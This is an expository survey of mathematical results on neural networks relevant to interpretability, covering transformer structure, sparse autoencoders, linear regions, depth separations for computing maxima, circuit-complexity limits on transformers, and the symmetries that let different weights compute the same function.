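# Mathematical properties of neural networks that bear on their interpretability: what is known and what remains open

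## Functions, weights, activations and what it means to describe them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps, with adjustable numbers that are set during training. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, contain billions of these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network in terms of its internal computation, whereas behavioural testing examines only how the network responds to inputs.

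Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because anything is hidden. The same is true of the finished network. Someone with all the weights can, given enough time, compute the output for any input and still be unable to explain in a page how the network produces it. How short and how certain such an explanation can be is partly a mathematical question.

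### Layers and transformers

The basic unit is a layer. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of numbers b, and passes each entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear operation σ:

σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron. A network chains layers, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. With two layers of neurons and a plain linear step at the end, the whole network is

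f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Without σ this expression would multiply out to a single matrix and a single added vector, however many layers it had.

The standard small example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The university course chapter *Breaking Through* explains that a network cannot compute XOR without a hidden layer (neurons between input and output) but can with one hidden layer. Two hidden neurons are enough. If their activations are a₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the output a₁ − 2a₂ is the XOR of x₁ and x₂.

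| Input (x₁, x₂) | a₁ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most language models are transformers, which use such layers as one ingredient. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. These vectors, one per token, form the residual stream, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of the architecture, one block of a transformer updates the residual stream h in two steps:

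h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The feed-forward part, MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), is a layer of neurons followed by a linear step, MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and it acts on each token's vector separately. Attention, written Attn, moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. To update position t, a head compares it with each position s that it can draw on, by means of two learned matrices Q and K:

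score(t, s) = (Q hₜ) · (K hₛ) / √k

where k is the length of the vectors Q hₜ and K hₛ. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total (an operation called softmax), which yields positive weights a(t, s) that add up to 1. With two more learned matrices V and O, it then adds O · Σₛ a(t, s) V hₛ to the residual stream at position t.

Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream after the last block equals the starting vectors plus the sum of everything the heads and feed-forward parts added. Barez and colleagues call this view central to interpretability, since it lets researchers split a computation into contributions. However, each contribution depends on all the earlier ones through σ and the softmax. The formulas also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that behaves like a linear map only for a fixed input.

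### The function, the weights and the activations

A question about what a network does can concern its function, its weights or its activations. The function maps each input to an output. The weights are the numbers that training set. The activations are the internal numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change from input to input while the weights stay the same.

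The small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) shows how much descriptions of a network can differ in size. Its task can be stated in three words, "addition modulo 113", which means finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. A complete table of the correct answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The residual stream has 128 numbers per token and the feed-forward part has 512 neurons, so the matrix from one to the other alone holds 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights. The neurons' activations at the final token, collected over all inputs, come to about 6.5 million numbers.

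For a given architecture, the weights determine the function, and together with an input they determine the activations, but the function determines neither the weights nor the activations. For example, a second network for XOR, σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁), agrees with the first on all four pairs of bits. Its neurons respond to "x₁ without x₂" and "x₂ without x₁", whereas in the first network one neuron counts the ones and the other detects that both bits are 1. On the input (½, ½) the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0, so whether they compute the same function depends on which inputs are allowed. Other changes to the weights, called parameter symmetries, preserve the output on every input. One such change is doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights.

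### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers describe activations in terms of features, but they disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activation space and circuit nodes among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Part of the confusion comes from using the word in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, a part of the model such as a neuron or a direction, from the content, a property of the input such as positive sentiment. In the content sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, and the direction that represents it, if there is one, is the vehicle.

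For a vehicle to represent a concept, Barez and colleagues require that its activation predict whether the concept is present and be causally relevant to that concept's expression in the network's behaviour. The neuron a₂ in the XOR table meets both requirements for the feature "both bits are 1". It is positive exactly when the feature holds, and forcing it to zero on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2. In a language model, neither test gives such a clear result, and more than one direction may pass both.

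Deep learning theory defines feature learning more precisely, as a change in the neural tangent kernel during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) sets out this definition. The kernel is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and it measures how far a small training step on one input moves the output on another. One can compute the change in K exactly without learning what any feature represents.

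A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out an identifiable part of its computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and define a circuit as any subgraph with at least one path from input to output. They define circuit error as the fraction of test inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full network. The entire network is therefore a circuit with zero error, so only small circuits are of interest. To run a circuit alone, Méloux and colleagues delete everything outside it. Other researchers replace the outside activations with their averages or with values from a different input, and these methods can give different errors. Nodes can also be features or units larger than neurons, such as whole attention heads.

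Features as nodes presuppose some way of finding features, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations h of the first, that rebuilds them from a large learned dictionary of directions:

z = σ(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz

Training adjusts E, b and D to make the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

as small as possible. The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of z state how much of each direction the activation contains. The list z is several times longer than h, because many researchers suspect that networks hold more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. The squared term rewards accurate rebuilding and the other term rewards leaving most entries of z at zero, with λ as the rate of exchange between them. A direct count of the nonzero entries would be the more natural penalty, but it has zero slope almost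 everywhere and so gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The columns of D usually have fixed length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free, by shrinking z and stretching the columns to match.

A low value of this expression shows that the dictionary reconstructs the activations well, but not that the network uses the dictionary's directions. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role.

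### Four questions about a description

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This definition is sensible, but it does not specify how long a description of the mechanisms may be or whether a rival description could serve equally well. It helps to ask four separate questions about any description of a network: whether it is faithful, meaning that it predicts what the network does within a stated error and on a stated set of inputs; whether it is short; whether it is unique, meaning that no incompatible description would pass the same tests; and whether anyone can find it with a feasible amount of computation.

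Parity, the many-bit version of XOR, shows how far the answers can differ. The output is 1 when the number of ones among n bits is odd. If s is that number, a single hidden layer of n neurons computes parity as

σ(s) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2) − 2σ(s − 3) + …

A table of all inputs and outputs is perfectly faithful but has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. The rule "1 if the number of 1s is odd" is equally faithful and fits on one line. "Always 0" is shorter still but wrong for half the inputs. Someone who has guessed the rule but can see only inputs and outputs must check every row to be sure of it, since the network might deviate on a single one. Knowing the weights makes this much easier, because the formula depends only on s, the number of 1s in the input, so 31 checks are enough, one for each value of s.

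The parity rule does not describe what happens inside the network. To test descriptions that do, Méloux and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which they call consistency. Each description includes a simple algorithm and a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. It is consistent if running the network for one step and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step. Many different descriptions can meet this criterion. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 different circuits with zero error, and on average about 536 consistent descriptions of each circuit.

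Méloux and colleagues could count the rival descriptions because their network has only 18 connections, which gives at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to try. The single 65,536-weight matrix in the modular-addition transformer allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ sets, too many for any computer to ever check. Having several descriptions is a problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs, but Méloux and colleagues grant that it is acceptable for someone who only wants to predict or steer the network.

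Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Attribution faithfulness, completeness and causal validity are all aspects of faithfulness. Stability includes whether two runs with different random seeds produce the same findings, so it is a practical check on uniqueness. Human interpretability overlaps with shortness, though some short formulas are harder to follow than a long explanation. None of the five covers how hard a description is to find, which is the one criterion about which theorems can tell us a good deal.

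### Assumptions that researchers work with

If every network were as disorderly as its number of weights allows, there would be little point in looking for short descriptions. Simon and colleagues name four core and "often implicit" assumptions that interpretability research relies on in the hope that networks are more orderly than this.

Linear representability is the assumption that features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space. If it holds, a researcher can measure a feature's strength with one dot product and change it by adding a multiple of a vector. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts have such directions, from a weak version, that some do. The evidence they review supports the weak version and includes counterexamples to the strong one.

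Locality is the claim that features and circuits are located in particular subsets of a model's components. The obvious candidates are single neurons, attention heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues report that individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to span several layers.

Sparsity is the assumption that each feature or circuit is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality is the assumption that complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular ones, so that we can describe the whole by combining descriptions of its parts.

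None of these has an agreed formal definition, although particular papers do give definitions. Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem to define features and circuits precisely and then use those definitions to formalise the four assumptions. They add that the field also lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The choice of definition can affect which theorems apply to a model. For example, a model with a million features, each active on one input in a thousand, is sparse in the sense just given. But an input activates a thousand features on average, so an account of a single prediction would be long, and a theorem that assumes few active features per input would not apply.

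### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including networks that nobody has built. But it cannot establish that a given trained network meets them, and the assumptions a proof needs (ReLU neurons, exact equality of outputs, weights that avoid some exceptional set) are often the hardest to check on a real model.

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose correct description they already know. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) provides such networks by turning a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. A method that fails to recover the program has a problem, but success is weaker evidence, because compiled weights may well be neater than any that training produces. Small trained networks avoid this objection, but results from them may not hold for large models. Méloux and colleagues concede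 that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the non-uniqueness to vanish at larger scale has to show why. That seems fair, at least until someone finds a way to count circuits in a large model.

Measurements on large trained networks are the only evidence of what training has produced. They hold only for the model, inputs and measurement method that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder, for example, returns a list of directions whether or not the network uses them. Some researchers therefore build or train networks differently, so that they can check a description of the network, sometimes with a proof. Such work can show that a network with a checkable description exists for a task, and how much worse it performs than an ordinary network. It leaves open whether the ordinary network also has such a description.

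## Theorems on what networks can compute

The oldest mathematical question about neural networks is which functions they can compute with suitable weights. The best-known answer is the universal approximation theorem: a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The theorem holds for ReLU and many other choices of the activation function σ. Mathematicians have proved several versions of it since the late 1980s.

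For functions of one number the proof is easy to follow. Pick points a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ inside the input interval and join the function's values there, and at the two ends, with straight lines. One hidden layer can compute the resulting zigzag exactly, by a formula that *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) calls the standard hinge representation:

f(x) = β₀ + α₀x + Σᵢ (αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁) σ(x − aᵢ)

α₀ is the slope before a₁, and αᵢ is the slope just after aᵢ. The i-th neuron outputs zero until x reaches aᵢ, then changes the slope to αᵢ. More points give a better fit. For x² on [0, 1], the error is at most 1/400 with 10 equal segments and at most 1/40,000 with 100.

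The resulting network is a table of slopes and contains no formula for squaring. The same recipe would work for a year of temperature readings, which no short formula fits. Because the theorem applies to every continuous function, it does not distinguish functions with short descriptions from other functions. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) points out that universal approximation works only on bounded domains and might require many neurons. For example, with 20 inputs, a grid with 10 points along each axis has 10²⁰ points.

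### Linear regions

No ReLU network computes x² exactly, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. For a given input, each neuron is either on (its input is positive) or off. So σ simply multiplies each entry by 1 or by 0, and the network with two hidden layers from the previous section becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which neurons are on. All inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same D₁ and D₂, and for them the expression multiplies out to a single matrix and a single added vector. These inputs form a region with flat sides. The converse also holds: some ReLU network computes any given continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

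Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe how the layers build these regions. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a hyperplane, where the neuron switches on. A second-layer neuron's boundary is flat inside each first-layer region but can change direction between regions, so it is called a bent hyperplane. Some boundaries have no effect on the output, for instance where every later neuron is off.

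The first XOR network in the previous section has three regions. If s = x₁ + x₂, its output is 0 when s is negative, s when s lies between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is larger than 1. This list is short and faithful on all real inputs. Larger networks can have too many regions to list. The layer of neurons in the modular-addition transformer can divide its input space into more than 10¹²⁰ regions, although the transformer receives only 12,769 different inputs. Even a complete list would give a separate linear formula for each region without explaining what the regions have in common.

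### Folding

Depth can multiply the number of regions very quickly. The standard example uses the function

t(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)

on the interval [0, 1]. It rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. Each half therefore covers the whole of [0, 1] once, as if someone had folded the interval in the middle and stretched it to its old length. If a second copy of t follows the first, it draws its full graph twice, the second time in mirror image, so t(t(x)) has four linear pieces. Every further copy adds a layer of two neurons and doubles the number of pieces.

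*Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a ReLU creates a new breakpoint wherever its input changes sign. In a network with one hidden layer, the input to each neuron is a straight line, which changes sign at most once, so each neuron adds at most one breakpoint. Such a network needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce the 1,023 breakpoints between 1,024 pieces. After nine folds, by contrast, the input to the neuron σ(x − ½) in the tenth copy is a zigzag that crosses ½ at 512 points, so this one neuron adds 512 breakpoints.

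| Copies of t | Neurons in the deep network | Linear pieces | Neurons needed with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,575 |

A result like this, in which a deep network is far smaller than any shallow network that computes the same function, is called a depth separation. The description "fold the interval ten times" is short and faithful, and it follows the network's layers. A list of the 1,024 pieces is equally faithful, but a reader could study it for some time without noticing the rule. At the points k/1024, where k is a whole number, the network with ten folds returns the last binary digit of k, which is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. The flattened version computes this too, with a separate entry for every case.

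### How many regions networks usually have

The folding network has carefully chosen weights, and few networks have nearly as many regions. Hanin and Rolnick studied networks at initialisation, when the weights are still random. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they proved that the average number of regions crossed by a straight line segment through the input space grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Going from 20 neurons to 40 squares the folding network's count but only about doubles the bound for a random network. Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), gives an upper bound on the expected number of activation regions, compared with a maximum that is exponential in depth.

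Both papers report experiments in which the number of regions stayed far below its maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped. The theorems suggest this but do not prove it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) describes a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to predict which patients in a COVID dataset were at risk. The number of regions dropped during training, and at the end no region had more than 22 faces.

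These results indicate that training does not normally produce anything as convoluted as the theoretical maximum. They do not make the list of regions usable, because a number of regions that is modest along one line can still be enormous in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick also proved that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. This gives a minimum for how far, on average, the linear formula for one input also holds for its neighbours, and that minimum shrinks as networks grow.

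### How many layers a maximum needs

Folding shows that depth can reduce the number of neurons a network needs. A separate question is whether a deep network can compute anything that a shallow one cannot, however wide. For exact computation, the answer depends on how many layers are needed to compute the maximum of n numbers. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 linear expressions (with constants allowed). Any number of layers that is enough for the maximum of n + 1 numbers is therefore enough for all of these functions.

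One hidden layer can compute the larger of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + σ(x₂ − x₁), and it can pass x₁ along as σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁). Repeatedly taking the larger number of each pair therefore finds the largest of n numbers in ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no network can do it in fewer. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights.

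For general weights the conjecture is false. Bakaev and colleagues computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament takes three. Their formula adds five terms, subtracts four others and halves the result. One of the added terms is

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) )

which takes one layer for the inner comparisons and one for the outer. When x₁ is the largest input, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs, so half the total is x₁. When x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and five of them minus four leaves one. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. Bakaev and colleagues extended the trick to n numbers, for which they need ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 layers.

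For any ReLU network, however deep, some ReLU network with two hidden layers computes exactly the same function. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved this in October 2026 in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. One hidden layer is not enough, since it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* had noted that nobody knew of a function that requires more than two. The result is very new, but Brunck and colleagues give two different proofs, cite two concurrent proofs by other researchers, and provide a version of one of their own in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

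The construction with two hidden layers is very wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) makes the original construction smaller and gives an exact formula for the number of neurons. For the maximum of ten numbers, it uses 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while the tournament needs 31 neurons in four layers.

A much narrower network with two hidden layers may still be found, but Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that the wider layer must have at least roughly n²/8 neurons to compute the maximum of n numbers. The maximum has a crease for every pair of inputs, where one overtakes the other as the largest. A narrow first layer misses many of these creases, and by a theorem about graphs, there must then be a group of inputs among which it misses all of them. If the other inputs are very negative,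 the first layer acts linearly on this group, so the later layers alone must compute the group's maximum. Repeating the argument gives bounds for deeper networks. For 65,536 numbers, the width must be at least about 430 million with two hidden layers and about 264,000 with three.

The number of layers needed also depends on which weights are allowed. Brunck and colleagues' networks contain fractions with many different primes in their denominators, whereas computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that networks with binary-fraction weights need at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. The 2025 construction of Bakaev and colleagues uses only binary fractions and is within one layer of this bound. Cheng's *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (2026)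 shows that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, although they cannot compute the maximum itself.

These results give researchers reason to be careful about inferring a network's algorithm from its task and number of layers. Someone studying a network that finds the largest of five numbers would probably look for neurons that hold the largest number found so far, but the terms in Bakaev and colleagues' network are mostly sums of two inputs that cancel later. Impossibility theorems can also rule out a description of a network before anyone looks at its weights. For example, a single hidden layer cannot return the exact maximum of three numbers for all inputs. At most, it can come close on a bounded set of inputs.

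### Transformers and constant-depth circuits

For transformers, the most useful impossibility results come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits, one for each input length n, in which the number of gates grows at most polynomially in n and the depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) is bounded by a constant independent of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (1 if more than half of the gate's inputs are 1), and a gate may have any number of inputs. Addition, multiplication, sorting and parity are in TC⁰.

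Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, if its internal numbers have at most on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. This is because a transformer does most of its computation in parallel and little in sequence. An attention head adds up n numbers, which a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do. The feed-forward part is easier still, since it treats each token separately. So a fixed number of layers can be computed by a circuit of fixed total depth.

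A natural problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements. This problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows like log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it, and Safran calls the question a major open problem.

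Suppose researchers describe a model as updating the order of the cups once per instruction, within a single pass. The model has a fixed number of layers, so the description cannot be right for long enough lists. The model must be using a shortcut, failing on long inputs, or both. However, the bound concerns growth with n, so it does not rule out any algorithm claimed only for lists of up to ten instructions. For lists that short, a large enough transformer could store the whole table of answers.

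Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because a language model reads each token it writes as input on the next pass. It can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so it has to do only one rearrangement at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that, with a slightly generalised layer normalisation, transformers that may write a number of steps polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Part of the computation's working memory is then in the text, and a description of a single pass covers only one step of the algorithm.

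Extra layers also help if their number grows with the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the same two researchers proved that a depth proportional to log n is enough for the cup problem. Much as in the tournament, the network combines each pair of neighbouring instructions into one rearrangement, then does the same with the results, halving the length of the list each time.

### Transformer computations as programs

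Upper bounds only rule algorithms out. To describe algorithms that a transformer could implement, *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token. Its "select" operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, as attention scores do. "Aggregate" then averages a chosen value over the marked positions, like the weighted sum in an attention head. All other operations apply to each position separately and correspond to the feed-forward part.

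A program can test whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros, for example, by selecting all positions, averaging the bits and checking whether the average exceeds ½. This takes one attention head and one feed-forward step. A program can reverse a string of length n, with positions counted from 0, by having each position t select position n − 1 − t and copy its value. To find n, an earlier head averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n, and a feed-forward step inverts the result. The program thus shows how many successive layers the method needs. Tracr, the compiler from the previous section, takes RASP programs as input.

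The original language allows more than a real transformer does, because its position-by-position operations can be any function, including ones that would need an enormous feed-forward layer. Later variants match particular architectures exactly. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) defined B-RASP, in which all values are true or false, and proved that its programs recognise the same sets of strings as a type of transformer in which each head attends to exactly one earlier or later position and has no other information about position. No such transformer computes parity for strings of every length, although parity is in TC⁰. A small change in what attention can do therefore changes which descriptions are possible.

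A program in one of these languages is close to an ideal description, because it is short, precise and matched to the transformer architecture. But a proof that a program exists for a task does not show that a transformer trained on that task runs it, or that it solves the task by any exact method. Every theorem in this section has the same limitation, since each concerns possible weights and training reaches only some of them. According to Simon and colleagues, this is why deep learning theory has moved from studying what is possible towards predicting what training does. The folding network, for example, has only 20 neurons and a one-line description, yet Safran cites significant evidence that functions that oscillate as fast as the one it computes are difficult to learn efficiently.

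## Theorems on different weights that compute the same function

Many weight settings of the same architecture can compute the same function because of parameter symmetries, the changes to the weights mentioned in the first section that preserve the output. The set of all these settings is the function's fiber. If two networks in a fiber work differently inside, no test on inputs and outputs can tell them apart, so a description that fits only one of them needs evidence from the weights.

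### Reordering and rescaling

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output computes

f(x) = v₁σ(a₁ · x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(aₙ · x + bₙ) + c

where aᵢ contains the input weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias and vᵢ is its output weight. The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum, so the neurons can trade places, together with their weights, in n! ways. For the 512 neurons of the modular-addition transformer, that is more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings. Anyone who compares two separately trained networks must therefore match up their neurons first.

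The other standard symmetry follows from σ(λz) = λσ(z), which holds for every positive λ. If we multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by λ and divide its output weight by λ, its contribution stays the same:

(v/λ) σ(λa · x + λb) = v σ(a · x + b)

Each neuron has its own λ, so a fiber extends continuously in at least n directions, provided no neuron's weights are all zero. In a deeper network, both symmetries apply to each hidden layer separately.

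Because of rescaling, the size of a single weight carries no information. A neuron with an input weight of 0.01 and an output weight of 100 computes the same function as one whose input and output weights are both 1. Ranking neurons by the size of their input weights is therefore arbitrary. Rescaling does not change the product of a neuron's input and output weights or the set of inputs that switch it on, so these quantities are not arbitrary.

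Other activation functions have other symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. Rescaling does not work for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weight without changing the network's function. Together with reordering, this gives 2ⁿ · n! equivalent settings. Mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under certain conditions, there are no others, and two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture. ReLU networks that compute the same function can have different architectures, since Brunck and colleagues' theorem shows that every deep ReLU network has an equivalent with two hidden layers.

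### Reversed neurons

ReLU networks with the same function can differ in more than order and scale. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the example of

f(x) = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g(x) = σ(2 − x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each neuron of g has the input weights and bias of its counterpart in f with the signs reversed. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for every z, subtracting g from f leaves

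(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0

so the two networks agree everywhere. Yet, except on the boundaries themselves, each neuron of g is on exactly where its counterpart in f is off.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neurons on in f | Neurons on in g | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 1, 2 and 3 | −6 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 and 3 | −5 |
| (−3, 0) | 2 | 1 and 3 | −4 |
| (−3, −3) | 2 and 3 | 1 | −2 |

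Both networks have the same linear regions, with the same formula in each, so a list of regions describes both. But a description of what the neurons in one network respond to does not apply to the other, because the first neuron of f is on when x₁ + x₂ is more than 2, and the first neuron of g is on when it is less.

Ramakrishnan proved that, for one hidden layer, the only symmetries are reversals of this kind and the obvious ones, which are reordering, rescaling and changes involving superfluous neurons. A neuron with an output weight of 0 can have any input weights, and a neuron whose input weights are all 0 only adds a constant, which the output bias could supply. Two neurons whose input weights and biases are the same up to a positive factor can split their combined effect in any proportion or merge into one. Ramakrishnan gives a short program that removes such redundancy. For example,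 it would replace 2σ(4s) + 3σ(s) with the single neuron σ(11s).

The proof relies on the crease that each ReLU neuron makes in the graph of the function along the neuron's boundary. If f and g are equal, f − g is zero everywhere, so all the creases must cancel. Only neurons with the same boundary can cancel each other's creases. After we remove the neurons that f and g have in common, only pairs of the form σ(z) − σ(−z) can remain, and each pair equals the linear expression z. These linear expressions must add up to a constant that the output biases cancel.

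In the example they do, because the input weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero. Ramakrishnan shows that reordering and rescaling account for the whole fiber if three conditions hold: no output weight is 0, no two neurons have the same boundary, and no selection of the vectors vᵢaᵢ, each with a plus or a minus sign, adds up to zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1. Uniqueness up to order and scale is therefore generic, meaning that it fails only for exceptional weight settings, where a small random change restores it.

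The condition on sums is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues report an earlier theorem as ruling out further symmetries whenever no two neurons have the same boundary, but the three neurons of f have different boundaries and f still has a further symmetry. Exceptional weights are also common in networks written by hand, because people prefer round numbers. In the parity network from the first section, two neurons contribute −2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2), which equals −2σ(1 − s) + 2σ(2 − s) − 2 for every s, so that network also has an equivalent version with reversed neurons.

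Training will hardly ever produce such a coincidence exactly, but it may come close. If the first neuron of f had the input weights (1.01, 1), reversing all three neurons would change the output by only 0.01 · x₁. Theorems about exact equality do not cover such near-symmetries, which may matter as much as exact symmetries to someone trying to describe a trained network.

### Two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer, extra symmetries no longer depend on coincidences. The second layer's inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so some of that layer's weights don't affect the function the network computes. Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out the consequences for bottleneck networks, in which the first hidden layer has no more neurons than there are inputs.

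A second-layer neuron whose weights and bias are all negative never switches on, so those weights can take any other negative values. If they are all positive, the neuron is never off and acts as a linear function, and the output bias can make up for a shift in the neuron's own bias. An always-on neuron can also make reversals possible again. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are not negative,

σ(y₁ − 1) + σ(y₁ + y₂) = σ(1 − y₁) + σ(2y₁ + y₂) − 1

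because the always-on neuron absorbs the linear difference between σ(y₁ − 1) and σ(1 − y₁). For generic weights, Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the always-on neurons are fewer than the layer's inputs and also fewer than the network's outputs.

A less obvious case is what they call a hidden hyperplane, a first-layer boundary that leaves no trace in the function. Consider

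σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1)

The neuron σ(x₁) has its boundary at x₁ = 0. But the outer neuron stays off until σ(x₁) is more than 1, so the output does not change there. We can therefore move the boundary and adjust the outer bias to match:

σ(σ(x₁ + t) − σ(x₂) − 1 − t)

This is the same function for every t ≥ −1, so the first neuron's threshold can be 1 or any lower number. Even the direction to which it responds is open, because the function also equals

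σ(σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₂) − 1)

where the first neuron responds to the difference between the inputs. "This neuron detects positive x₁" may be a correct reading of one set of weights, but the function does not require any neuron that does so.

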